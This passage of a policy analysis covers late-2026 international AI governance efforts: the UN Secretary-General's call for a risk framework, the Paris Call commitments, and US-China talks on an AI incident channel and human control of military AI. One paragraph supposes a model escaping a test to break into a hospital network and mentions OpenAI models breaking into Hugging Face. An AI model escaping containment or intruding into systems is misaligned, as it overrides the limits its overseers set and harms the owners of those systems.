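UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest proposal on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight. He also asked for openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

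The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. He also said AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Even a shared definition of a serious incident would be useful. If 190 countries agreed on one, a government that restricted a model could cite that standard, and other governments could tell when that government had not met it. The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, which is meant to give every country the same evidence.

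The Secretary-General can't impose binding rules, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution in the Security Council. The UN's existing forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in July and is not meant to produce a treaty, as GDN Online reported. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to hold governments to his deadline.

Poorer countries at the summit wanted the means to develop AI themselves, which testing rules don't provide. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. Most of those chips would have to come from American companies under American licences, so the proposal depends on US export controls, which a safety framework would not change.

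### The Paris Call

Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron had gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. More signatories joined after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and remains open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine governments. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

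The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results. They also plan to share warnings about serious incidents and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers commit to keeping a way to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, two stages that European and Chinese rules cover poorly.

Other promises are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets each company decide when this condition is met. They will also comply with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so a developer in a country without such standards has promised nothing new.

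Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Paris Call declaration too weak, and that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

The Call could still make test results comparable between countries, which would help institutes that rely on voluntary access, as Britain's does. It offers nothing to a country that fears losing access to a model. The opening lines refer to AI that is "widely available to all", but the signatories did not promise to consult one another before cutting off access. This omission is odd for a meeting in Paris, given Macron's warning after the June cut-off.

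### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither the UN's proposal nor the Paris Call can achieve much without the United States and China, which build the most capable models. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

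On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's network, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Washington might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick warning from Beijing through an incident channel would make that less likely. But the warning would also reveal what the model could do, so each government has a reason to keep quiet. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

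The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the official Chinese account, published by Xinhua, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump mentions cooperation on "super intelligence", but neither refers to military decisions.

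Bessent could still be right despite this difference, since official summaries leave out a great deal. But when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments said so publicly. The agreement Bessent described is wider, covering all major military action, and so far only one side has reported it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Inspecting another country's military software would be far more intrusive than counting missiles.

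The bargain did not include the chip controls, which the Commerce Department had tightened three days before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He saw no conflict between that race and the military agreement. The two need not conflict, since the United States and the Soviet Union also limited some weapons while competing to build others. The two presidents can take up the subject again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
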